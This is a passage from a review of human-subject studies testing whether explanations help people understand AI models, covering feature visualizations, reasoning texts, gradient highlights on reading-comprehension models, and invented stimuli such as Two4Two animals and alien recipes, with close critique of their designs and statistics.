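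Participants didn't necessarily understand what a unit detects, though. A few said the weakly activating images were a crucial clue, because they could rule out a photograph that resembled those. In a second experiment, some trials showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Accuracy on those trials was 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. This experiment also found no significant difference between 10 experts and 13 lay people (*p* = 0.44).

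### When the options themselves give hints

A small change to the task made intuition more useful. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly.

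Suppose the photograph shows a dog against a blue sky, and the squares cover the dog's head in one copy and a patch of sky in the other. Most people will guess that the copy with the visible head activates the unit more, whichever unit is being tested. This guess is reasonable because the photograph activates the unit strongly, and the dog is more likely than the sky to be the cause.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested several rules of this kind. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, although neither rule uses any information about the unit.

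The table gives the percentage of correct choices in this task and the earlier one, including a repeat of the earlier task that Zimmermann and colleagues ran online.

| Task | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs, 10 people in a laboratory | close to 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Two different photographs, 130 people per group online | not tested | 65 | 84 |
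| Two covered copies, 50 people per group online | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

With the covered copies, participants with reference images scored about 17 points above chance, but participants without them already scored 10 points above it. The images therefore added only six or seven points, and even that may overstate their effect, because the groups also differed in training and selection. Participants with reference images had to answer a whole block of practice questions correctly before starting. The group without them did not, because the practice questions had no obvious answer.

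Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores. The two lead researchers, who designed the task, took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to pairs of different photographs and tested 767 units in nine models. Participants who saw photographs as reference images scored about 80% for every model. The researchers compared this with 50% and had no group without reference images. Borowski and colleagues' result suggests that people without reference images would score about 50% for GoogLeNet, one of the nine models. That is probably a fair guess for the other eight too, but the researchers didn't test it.

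The 80% also depends on how the researchers chose the two photographs, which normally came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and participants with synthetic images scored close to chance, which was 50% in both versions. A score of 80% therefore shows that people can tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least, but not that they can predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

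### Finding the sentence that mattered

Before answering, many recent language models generate a long text in which they seem to plan, calculate and check their work. People often read this text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones.

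They used texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, generated for 15 school arithmetic problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they did the following:

1. They chose a target sentence and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving the problem and the rest of the text as they were.
2. They had the model generate the target sentence again.
3. A separate language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, on a scale up to 10.
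4. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target. A rating of 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers left out cases in between.

The models always generated their most probable next word, so random variation could not change the result. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have generated that sentence again.

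Participants saw the problem and the reasoning text up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the sentence that the model generated after that deletion.

In one problem, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

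- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, the announcement that the model would break the problem down. When C was removed, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Apparently C led the model to list the facts, and without it the model started planning instead. B looks like the answer because it is the only option that mentions the 60 metres, but the problem also gives this distance, so it remains available to the model after B is removed.

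Eighty people with university degrees, all native English speakers, answered 50 such questions. They got 29% right on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People who had come across reasoning texts before did no better than those who hadn't, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

The participants often agreed. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was right on only 10 (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible for 25 questions, since 11 correct answers would be 44%. If the popular answers were unrelated to the right ones, 10 or more of them would still be right about 7% of the time. They are therefore only weak evidence that readers share any correct intuition.

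Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is about five standard errors below chance, so people's intuition led them away from the right answer on these questions. Each model had only about 25 questions, so the choice of questions may have contributed to the difference between the models.

### What the deletions leave out

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning texts. The result depends heavily on what counts as using a sentence.

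Deleting one sentence at a time can miss dependencies on information that appears twice. In another of Qwen-3's texts, the target sentence gives the number of sheep in Charleston as 4 times 20. Most participants thought it depended on an earlier statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which is sensible because the calculation needs this fact. But the text repeats the fact just before the target, so deleting the earlier statement changed nothing. The researchers would have had to delete both statements to detect the dependency, and the fact would still have appeared in the problem.

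The test also covers only the next sentence, so a deletion that only delays a step counts as much as one that changes the answer. Without the announcement in James's problem, for example, the model may have written a sentence or two of planning and then stated the length of a sprint anyway.

Always choosing the most probable word also means that, when two continuations are almost equally probable, deleting even a trivial remark can change which one the model chooses. In one of DeepSeek-R1's texts, "Okay, let's see" was the right answer because the model checked its result when the remark was there and went straight to the total when it was missing. To measure the remark's influence, the researchers could have randomly sampled many continuations with and without it and compared how often the model checked its result.

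The language model that rated similarity can also be too strict. One target sentence calculates a quarter of 16 by dividing 16 by 4. After the deletion, the model began to calculate 25% of 16 by multiplying by 0.25. The rating model counted this as a change, although the two calculations are equivalent. The researchers checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them, so the ratings matched their own idea of sameness, but other people may judge sameness differently.

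Easy arithmetic may be an unusual case too. Both models solved every problem, and they might have done so with much of the text missing. On harder problems, later steps may depend more on earlier results, and readers may see these dependencies more easily. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could follow the reasoning. They expect similar results elsewhere, but they tested only this type of problem and two models.

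They also suggest that models use language under very different rules from people. To support this, they would need to know how well readers do the same task with a person's reasoning, since readers might do just as badly. A person thinking aloud also says "okay, let's see", and nobody can delete the remark and have them think the same thought again.

### Comparing intuition across tests

Raw scores are hard to compare between tests with different numbers of options. A standard correction for guessing assumes that people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess blindly on the rest. If the chance level is *c*, their expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

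The table applies this to the scores people reached by intuition. For the reasoning texts, participants could see the text but had no information about how the model had used it, so they had to read it as they would read anyone's reasoning.

| Task | Chance (%) | Score (%) | Share known, *k* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the wrong label, experiment 1 | 20 | 81 | 76 |
| Guessing the wrong label, experiment 2 | 20 | 73 | 66 |
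| Unit activation, two different photographs | 50 | about 50 | about 0 |
| Unit activation, two covered copies | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Reasoning text, DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 37.8 | 17 |
| Reasoning text, Qwen-3 | 25 | 20.9 | −5 |

The number of options is a poor predictor of how well people will do using intuition alone. People did best on the test with the most options, because their similarity judgments match the classifier's.

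The formula doesn't fit the results for Qwen-3, because it implies that participants knew the answers to −5% of the questions. They must sometimes have had a definite idea that was wrong. Suppose people follow their intuition on a share *m* of the questions, are right on a share *q* of those, and guess on the rest. Their score is then *mq* + (1 − *m*)*c*. Intuition raises the score above chance if *q* is greater than *c* and lowers it if *q* is smaller. If participants followed their intuition on half of the questions about Qwen-3, it was right about 17% of the time.

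Comparing a score with chance therefore overstates an explanation's benefit when people's intuition agrees with the model, and understates it when their intuition misleads them. For example, if people score 21% by intuition and 30% with an explanation, the explanation has added nine points, although the score is only five points above chance.

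## Reading comprehension with a model that contradicts its readers

Readers' intuition happened to mislead them on Qwen-3's reasoning texts. González and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training a question-answering model to give answers that no sensible reader would expect. They then tested whether explanations helped people predict the model's answers. A participant who simply answers the questions correctly will usually fail to predict what the model answers.

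### Three models and some misleading sentences

The task was reading comprehension. A model receives a question and a short passage from Wikipedia, and picks a stretch of words from the passage as its answer. The researchers used three models, all based on the language model BERT:

- an accurate model, which answered about 75% of the study's questions correctly
- a weaker model, which scored about 20 points lower than the accurate one
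- an odd model, trained to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears

One question was "when was the latin version of the word norman first recorded?" A reader would answer "9th century", but the odd model's rule gives "recorded". About 15% of the odd model's answers were right, so someone who always gives the true answer would match it about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for the accurate model. If the questions were balanced so that a model was right on half of them, the same person would score 50%.

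The researchers also used passages with distractors, which are sentences meant to fool models but not people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, generated them by changing names and numbers in the question and turning it into a statement with a made-up answer. Online workers then corrected the grammar. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had correctly answered who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII then changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

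Such distractor sentences reduced the average score of 16 models from 75% to 36%, where the score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. People's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when the distractor was chosen at random.

The distractors made less difference in González and colleagues' study. The accurate model's score fell only from 0.79 to 0.66, so its answers still matched readers' answers most of the time. The distractors should hardly affect the odd model, because Jia and Liang put them at the end of the passage and the odd model searches for the first occurrence of a word.

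### Predicting the answers

In the first experiment, 123 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted the answers of either the accurate or the odd model. They were split into 12 groups of about ten, which differed in the model, whether the passages had distractors, and whether people saw no explanation, plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Both gradient methods also appeared in the first dog-breed study, but here they score words instead of pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up plain gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

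Each participant saw 35 questions, which gave about 4,300 responses in total. For each one, they marked the words they thought the model had chosen, then saw its actual answer. While making their predictions, participants with explanations saw highlights on the ten words that most influenced where the model's answer began and the ten that most influenced where it ended. These were often the same words.

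The table shows how often participants matched the model and how often they gave the true answer, in percent. It leaves out each person's first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as training.

| Model and passages | No explanation: model | No explanation: truth | Integrated Gradients: model | Integrated Gradients: truth | Plain gradients: model | Plain gradients: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
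| Accurate, ordinary | 45 | 46 | 84 | 88 | 79 | 81 |
| Accurate, distractors | 38 | 48 | 52 | 35 | 49 | 60 |
| Odd, ordinary | 16 | 48 | 58 | 22 | 69 | 6 |
| Odd, distractors | 12 | 34 | 63 | 18 | 72 | 15 |

Without explanations, participants did not work out the odd model's rule, even though they saw its answer after every question. Both kinds of highlights helped a lot. On ordinary passages, Integrated Gradients worked better than plain gradients for the accurate model (84% to 79%), but plain gradients worked better for the odd model (69% to 58%). González and colleagues conclude that a researcher who tested only the accurate model could pick the wrong method.

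They say that participants without explanations relied on belief bias, meaning that people gave the answer they thought was right. This can't be the full explanation, because people normally get far more than 48% of such questions right. When Pafla and colleagues asked 40 people questions from a similar dataset, 88.5% of the answers were correct. In the odd model's group without explanations, at least 36% of answers matched neither the model nor the truth.

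The baseline for the accurate model is also strangely low. People who answered the questions as accurately as Pafla and colleagues' participants would have matched the model about two thirds of the time, but the group without explanations matched it only 45% of the time. The 39-point advantage of Integrated Gradients therefore partly reflects this low baseline.

González and colleagues suggest this happened because people who notice that a model makes mistakes expect more of them but don't know when, so they may replace a right answer with a bad guess. This group gave the true answer 58% of the time across all 35 questions but only 46% of the time on the last 20, which implies about 74% on the first 15. That decline fits the explanation, but boredom could also have caused it.

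Prior knowledge would also have helped on the passages with distractors. Participants shown plain gradients gave the true answer more often than the accurate model's answer, and González and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants relied on their beliefs. But someone who always gave the true answer would have matched the accurate model about two thirds of the time, more often than either group with highlights did.

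### The first 15 questions

For the accurate model, the ranking of the two methods depends on whether the first 15 questions are left out. González and colleagues report the results for all 35 questions in the appendix to their published paper. The table compares how often participants matched the model, in percent.

| Model and passages | Integrated Gradients, all 35 | Plain gradients, all 35 | Integrated Gradients, last 20 | Plain gradients, last 20 |
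|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, ordinary | 71 | 82 | 84 | 79 |
| Accurate, distractors | 46 | 57 | 52 | 49 |
| Odd, ordinary | 34 | 64 | 58 | 69 |
| Odd, distractors | 36 | 63 | 63 | 72 |

Over all 35 questions, plain gradients are ahead in every row, so there is no reversal. Leaving out a training period can be reasonable, but the researchers apparently chose the cutoff after seeing accuracy rise at around 15 questions. An explanation's usefulness also depends on how long people need to learn from it.

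Even with the cutoff, the evidence that Integrated Gradients is better for the accurate model is weak. Each group gave only about 200 answers after the first 15 questions, so the five-point difference has a standard error of about four points, or more if people differ in ability. For the odd model, the researchers report that the 11-point difference in the other direction is statistically significant.

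The results still support a weaker version of their conclusion, that the choice of model can greatly affect the size of the gap between two methods, even if it doesn't change which one does better. Over all questions on ordinary passages, plain gradients lead by 11 points for the accurate model and by 30 for the odd one.

The participants who saw Integrated Gradients for the odd model seem to have learned late and suddenly. If every answer counts equally in the averages, they matched the model on about 2% of the first 15 questions on ordinary passages and 58% of the rest. They also got faster, averaging 42 seconds per question over the whole test but 17 seconds over the last 20 questions. They may have studied the highlights for a while before finding the rule. With about ten people per group, a few quick learners among those who saw plain gradients could account for much of the difference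 between the methods.

### How easy the odd rule is to see

The odd model's answer is a word from the question, and a good heatmap would probably highlight that word in both the question and the passage. This would be a form of label leakage, because participants could do well by choosing the highlighted word that appears in both places, without noticing that it is always the last word of the question or that the model picks its first occurrence.

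The researchers could have checked for this by adding questions without highlights at the end. Participants who had learned the rule would have kept scoring well, while those who had read the answer off the highlights would have fallen back to about 16%.

A less visible rule, such as answering correctly unless the question contains a certain word, would make a harder test. The highlights would then have to show why the model went wrong, not just mark its answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) uses text classifiers with known shortcuts of this kind to evaluate highlighting methods. It finds that versions of a method other researchers had dismissed can reveal shortcuts better than supposedly superior ones. Plain gradients may therefore have done well on the odd model because they marked the relevant words more clearly, not because of readers' beliefs.

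González and colleagues compared only these two methods, which are closely related. We can't tell from their results whether a model that contradicts its readers would change the ranking of explanations that differ more, such as example passages or written reasons.

### Choosing the better of two models

In the second experiment, 48 people each made 30 choices between two models, looking at highlights from both side by side and choosing the model they thought would perform better. González and colleagues wrote that earlier studies of this kind had compared a sensible model with an obviously bad one, so they also compared the accurate model with the weaker but plausible one. The table shows how often participants chose the accurate model.

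| Accurate model compared with | Integrated Gradients (%) | Plain gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Odd model | 95 | 89 |
| Weaker model | 52 | 85 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the one in the second row is (*p* < 0.001). When the other model was plausible, people who saw Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. These results are the study's best evidence that an easy comparison can hide a large difference between methods, and they don't depend on excluding any answers.

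One reason may be that Integrated Gradients highlighted words that participants found irrelevant. In the comparison with the weaker model, about half of the comments on Integrated Gradients were complaints about this, versus about 15% of those on plain gradients. González and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients might still describe the models more accurately. Neural networks may well use words that seem irrelevant to people, and an expert might learn something from seeing them.

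It is less clear that this comparison stops people from relying on prior knowledge. One participant rejected a model because the answer had to be a year and the model had not highlighted one. That is a sensible way to choose a question-answering model, but it requires already knowing what a right answer would look like.

The 85% for plain gradients is also too high for participants to have judged only by which model had the right answer. If they had picked the model that was right and guessed whenever both were right or both were wrong, they would have chosen the more accurate model about 60% of the time, since the models were about 20 points apart. Perhaps the more accurate model's highlights looked tidier. Each participant compared the same two models 30 times, so someone who decided early which style of highlighting was better could have repeated that choice throughout. With only about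 12 people per group, the results could reflect a few such decisions.

Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated. Pafla and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients on reading comprehension, but with a different task. Participants gave it the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, even though the group that saw it was slightly (not significantly) more accurate than the rest. Unconvincing highlights may do little harm when half the answers are wrong and people can check the passage themselves, but they are a bigger problem when people have to choose between two models based on the highlights.

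### Should people see explanations during the test?

González and colleagues showed people an explanation of the answer they had to predict. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test to prevent label leakage. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) takes the same position and adds that even a trivial explanation can encode the model's output.

González and colleagues object that withholding explanations makes the test too hard. They argue that unless the task is very easy, researchers can't show people enough examples to learn how a model behaves, and people who can't learn this will fall back on their beliefs. They also object that participants train under one condition and take the test under another. To limit leakage, they highlight ten words at a time instead of only the answer.

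Highlighting ten words makes the answer harder to find, but people can still narrow it down. This is clearest with the odd model, since few of the highlighted words are likely to appear in both the question and the passage.

The worry about learning is reasonable, given the memory problems in Hase and Bansal's forward test. But people can sometimes learn a model's behaviour from very few examples, as Colin and colleagues' participants did with a classifier of huskies and wolves. That classifier followed a simple rule, as does the odd model, so González and colleagues could have withheld the highlights for at least some of their questions.

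In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to make learning easier while still withholding explanations during the test. Their 173 participants predicted whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants didn't have to remember the explanations for long. They also edited each review to try to change the model's output, and could see the effect of their edits. On average, each participant saw the model's output for about 225 review versions.

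People recognise fake reviews with only about 60% accuracy, so prior knowledge gives them little help. The BERT model was right about 90% of the time. If people's mistakes are independent of the model's, someone who relies on their own judgement will match the model 58% of the time. The group without explanations scored 57.1%, and the group with Integrated Gradients scored 56.6%. None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions, so memory was probably not the only obstacle in earlier studies.

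The editing task gave clearer results. The table shows how often participants managed to change the BERT model's output, for three of the groups.

| Explanation during training | Training reviews (%) | Test reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Highlights and lists of typical words | 40.6 | 31.6 |

Integrated Gradients helped people only while they could see its explanations. The last group saw highlights from a simpler model that imitated BERT, along with the 20 words it most strongly associated with each class. They kept most of their advantage after the explanations were removed. Both methods would have appeared helpful in a test with explanations present, but people learned something they could use later only from the lists.

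Which test is better depends on how people will use the explanation. Someone checking a single output can already see it and its explanation, so a better test would have participants look at both and judge whether the output is right. If people are meant to anticipate what a model will do on new inputs, they won't have the explanation yet, and Hase and Bansal's rule makes more sense.

Recent work still follows that rule. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models as participants, withholds explanations during the test because they would leak the label. This doesn't always prevent leakage. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that explanations can reveal hidden class names.

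## Invented animals and alien recipes: material nobody knows in advance

González and colleagues left their participants' prior knowledge intact and trained a model to go against it. Other researchers try to rule out prior knowledge by inventing the subject matter, such as animals that a program generates for the study and nobody can recognise. *HIVE* takes a milder approach by using unfamiliar bird species, though a birdwatcher may still recognise some of them.

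In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) argue that ordinary photographs let participants' prior knowledge affect their reasoning and are hard to change one thing at a time. They cite Alqaraawi and colleagues, who noticed that some participants in a study of heatmaps began to reason about particular pieces of horse-riding equipment, evidently because they knew more about riding than the others did. Editing a photograph is difficult because a dog pasted onto a new background, for example, can look suspicious.

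### Peeky and Stretchy

Two4Two is a program that generates pictures of two kinds of invented animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Four blocks form the spine, and two at each end form the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair sits closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. Researchers can also set the animal and background colours, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the animal's posture.

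To tie an attribute to the label, researchers change how often it occurs with each animal, for example by making more Peekies than Stretchies blue. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did this with colour and block shape. They let the leg positions of the two animals overlap slightly, so that some animals could be either. Among these ambiguous animals, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so the classifier could improve its accuracy by using colour. Block shape was correlated with leg position. Among animals whose legs clearly identified them, Peekies were mostly cubic and Stretchies mostly round, but shape did not help to distinguish the ambiguous ones. Background and posture were unrelated to the label.

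A classifier may ignore a clue in its training data, so the researchers also measured what their model had learned. They generated pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and counted how often the prediction changed.

### Rating the attributes

For each of five attributes, participants answered "How relevant is this attribute for the system?" with "relevant" or "irrelevant" and justified their answer in writing. They earned an extra £0.40 for each correct answer.

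Before this, participants watched three videos, each under four minutes long, about the animals, machine learning and the explanation they would see. The example explanations in the videos contained different biases from those in the test. Participants answered comprehension questions after each video, and anyone who failed the same set twice had to leave the study.

There were three groups:

- The baseline group saw a plain grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the model's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
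- The counterfactual group saw rows in which one animal gradually changed until the model's prediction changed too. The model was an invertible network, so the researchers could shift its internal numbers towards the other class and turn the result back into an image.
- The concept group saw patterns that a program had found in the network's internal activity. Each pattern appeared as a row of five images with the matching regions highlighted.

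The grid is a more demanding baseline than no explanation, because people can learn a lot from a model's inputs and outputs. It still leaves room for improvement. Schuessler and colleagues showed a larger grid to 30 people, of whom 83% noticed that the model used the legs but only 43% noticed that it used colour. Sixt and colleagues first tested their own grid on 50 people. Of the 43 they analysed, 86% noticed the use of legs and 49% the use of colour.

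The researchers analysed data from 192 of the 240 people who finished the main study: 71 with the grid, 62 with counterfactuals and 59 with concepts. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Predictions changed (%) | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 41.7 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
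| Animal colour | Relevant | 7.1 | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 3.9 | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background colour | Irrelevant | 2.6 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 2.3–3.6 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (*p* = 0.44). People who saw counterfactuals did significantly better on legs and colour but worse on the background, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

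The counterfactual group scored higher partly because it answered "relevant" more readily. It recognised 91% of the relevant attributes, compared with 79% in the grid group, but rejected only 75% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 83%. Three of the five attributes were relevant, so always answering "relevant" would score 60%. When the two rates are added together for each group, the counterfactual group leads by only 4 points, with 166 to the grid group's 162.

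The researchers also read the written answers and excluded people who had badly misunderstood the task. This removed 9 of the 80 people with the grid, 18 with counterfactuals and 21 with concepts. If an explanation confuses people, excluding the confused ones makes it look better than it is.

The concept group scored below 50% on every attribute, so its members were not just guessing. About 81% of them called the background relevant, but only 32% said the same of colour or shape. One participant complained that the highlighting always covered at least the entire animal. Highlighting a region can't separate colour from shape, because both are in the same place.

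### What "relevant" means when the answer is known

The mistakes about the background are more understandable because the counterfactual images did change it slightly, by 0.045 on average on a scale where the legs moved by 0.66. Of the 21 people who reported noticing a change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

They had a point, since changing the background reversed 2.6% of predictions. Sixt and colleagues count the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. Making an animal redder usually pushed the output towards Stretchy, whereas making the background redder pushed it either way. Changing the block shape reversed 3.9% of predictions and bending the animal's body reversed 3.6%, yet the correct answer is "relevant" for one and "irrelevant" for the other. The researchers could measure these effects precisely because they had invented the data, but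 they still had to decide which effects counted as relevant.

The test also never required participants to distinguish attributes the model used from attributes that only varied with its output, because every attribute that varied with the output also counted as relevant. More people in the grid group identified shape than colour, although the model relied more on colour. They had probably seen that the animals on one side of the grid were cubic and those on the other side were round, which shows that shape varied with the output but not that the model used it. If the test had included an attribute that varied with the output but that the model ignored, the grid would have misled people, and counterfactuals might have worked better.

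### Expectations that survive

Participants knew nothing about Peekies and Stretchies when they arrived, but the first video taught them that leg position distinguishes the two. They could therefore have called the legs relevant without looking at any explanation.

Participants also had general expectations about pictures. Most people would guess, correctly in this case, that an animal's shape matters more than the colour behind it. In the grid group, 96% rejected the background, and some of them may have done so because of this expectation. A group that watched the introductory videos and then rated the attributes without seeing any predictions would have shown how large this effect was.

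Invented data offer a better remedy, which the study didn't use. The background could be relevant for half the participants and the animal's colour for the other half. An expectation that backgrounds don't matter would then hurt the first group and help the second.

Expectations about how classifiers work are harder to cancel out. Some participants thought a relevant attribute must fit every image. One reasoned that colour couldn't matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who argued this way missed the colour bias, while others realised that "more likely to be blue" was enough.

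### Recipes and medicine for aliens

With Two4Two, people have to discover what a model uses. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked the easier question of whether people can follow an explanation when everything they need is on the screen.

Participants read that a system had studied the food preferences of a group of aliens. They saw some observations about one alien, a list of if-then rules and a recommended meal, and judged whether the meal was consistent with the rules. In one example, it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. Under one rule, coughing or checking the news counts as "windy", and under another, the recommended meal for a windy weekend is fruit and grains, so that meal is consistent with the rules.

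The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they knew about food or their own tastes. Each question was about a different alien, so knowledge of earlier rules didn't help either. A dictionary on the screen listed, for example, which foods counted as grains. Half of the recommendations were consistent with the rules. In a second version with the same logical structure, the system recommended invented drugs for aliens' symptoms.

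Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. In one, participants worked out a recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one observation would make a suitable recommendation unsuitable for the alien, or the reverse.

Both studies varied the number of rules, the length of each rule's outcome, the number of newly defined concepts such as "windy", and how often the same conditions recurred. They also compared named concepts with rules that spelled out the full condition each time. The table shows the estimated effect on answer time, in seconds, for correct answers only.

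| Change to the explanation | Recipes, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in the outcome | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

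New concepts added the most time in all four columns, roughly 20 to 35 seconds when their number rose from one to five. To the researchers' surprise, people were faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when they gave it a name, perhaps because they had to look up a name on another line.

The effects on accuracy were small. In the 2018 study, only two effects would remain significant after correcting for its 30 tests. Both were in the medicine version, where longer explanations lowered accuracy and more new concepts raised it. In the 2019 study, no change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which put accuracy first and speed second, so that people took longer over hard questions instead of getting them wrong.

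Selection probably contributed too, because the results describe people who were already good at following such rules. Participants had to answer a full set of practice questions correctly. After this and a few other exclusions, 452 of 600 people remained in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second.

Neither study compared its alien version with one about human patients and sensible medical rules. That comparison would have shown how much prior knowledge matters, and whether a rule such as "coughing means windy" slows readers down because it is absurd. The similar results for recipes and medicine suggest that the wording matters little, but both versions were fictional.

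The studies also used no AI model, since the researchers wrote the rules by hand. Designers can therefore learn from the studies which rules are quick to read, but not whether reading them helps anyone understand a real model.

Later studies also use aliens. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) uses alien patients because the fictional setting allows precise control over task difficulty and the quality of the AI's advice. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), participants are zookeepers who have to find out which plants keep their aliens healthy. They learn from feedback and counterfactual explanations, so their task is closer to the discovery task in Two4Two.

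### Invented curves and cacti

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used invented material to test whether people need an accurate heatmap. The researchers argue that in earlier studies with images, intuition could make up for a poor heatmap. Their 200 participants saw irregular curves with unlabeled axes. Each curve was random except for one short stretch, where the researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). The heatmap marked the stretch but did not show whether it contained a peak or a valley, so it could not reveal the answer.

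Participants predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then 20 without. In one group, the highlighted area covered the correct stretch completely, apart from some noise. In the other three, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% overlapped. Average accuracy on the last 20 curves fell as the overlap shrank, from 69.0% to 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%. Guessing would score 50%.

The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but accuracy was clearly lower in the other two, where nobody scored above 75%. This is good evidence that the heatmap's position mattered, because the groups differed in nothing else. Simulated model error could not have affected the results either, because the "AI" was the rule that had generated the curves.

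Even with a correct heatmap, many participants stayed near 50%. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group described the right pattern afterwards, while 31 named something else. Wrong answers across the study included the curve's overall trend and the location of the highlighting. Without knowledge of the subject, people apparently relied on general ideas about what matters in a chart. Their low scores may reflect this unfamiliarity as much as a weakness of heatmaps. Participants in the Two4Two study at least had a list of five attributes to consider.

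Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, used familiar kinds of plants and fungi but invented the rules for classifying them. Their 99 participants learned when a flower has a scent, a mushroom is "tolerant" or a cactus grows slowly. The researchers avoided labels like "poisonous", which might have made people more cautious. For each kind of plant or fungus, participants studied two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without explanations.

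Explanations that merged equivalent conditions, such as "water or mud", improved accuracy. But because the objects were familiar, participants could still use some prior knowledge. For example, the rule for slow growth required a cactus to be short, which many people might have guessed. Participants were right about 82% of the items that fitted the rule and only 70% of those that didn't. Saribatur and colleagues point out that people find negative cases harder when a rule combines several conditions. A tendency to answer yes would produce the same gap, and both examples in the learning phase had been positive.

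### When removing knowledge removes too much

Sixt and colleagues believe a method that performs poorly on Two4Two would probably also fail on real images whose features overlap. This is plausible for highlighted regions, which have the same limitation in photographs. But someone who knows the subject may be able to compensate for that limitation. A dermatologist who sees a highlighted mole already has a good idea which of its properties could matter.

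Removing prior knowledge can also remove a way to catch mistakes, as with the numbered classes in *HIVE*. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that intuition about which features matter helps people detect a model's errors from its explanations.

The choice of material could affect which type of explanation works best. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that participants in the alien zoo learned more from counterfactuals that changed the input as little as possible than from more plausible ones. Plausibility may be more useful to doctors, who can tell a realistic patient from an impossible one, than to participants with no prior knowledge of the aliens.

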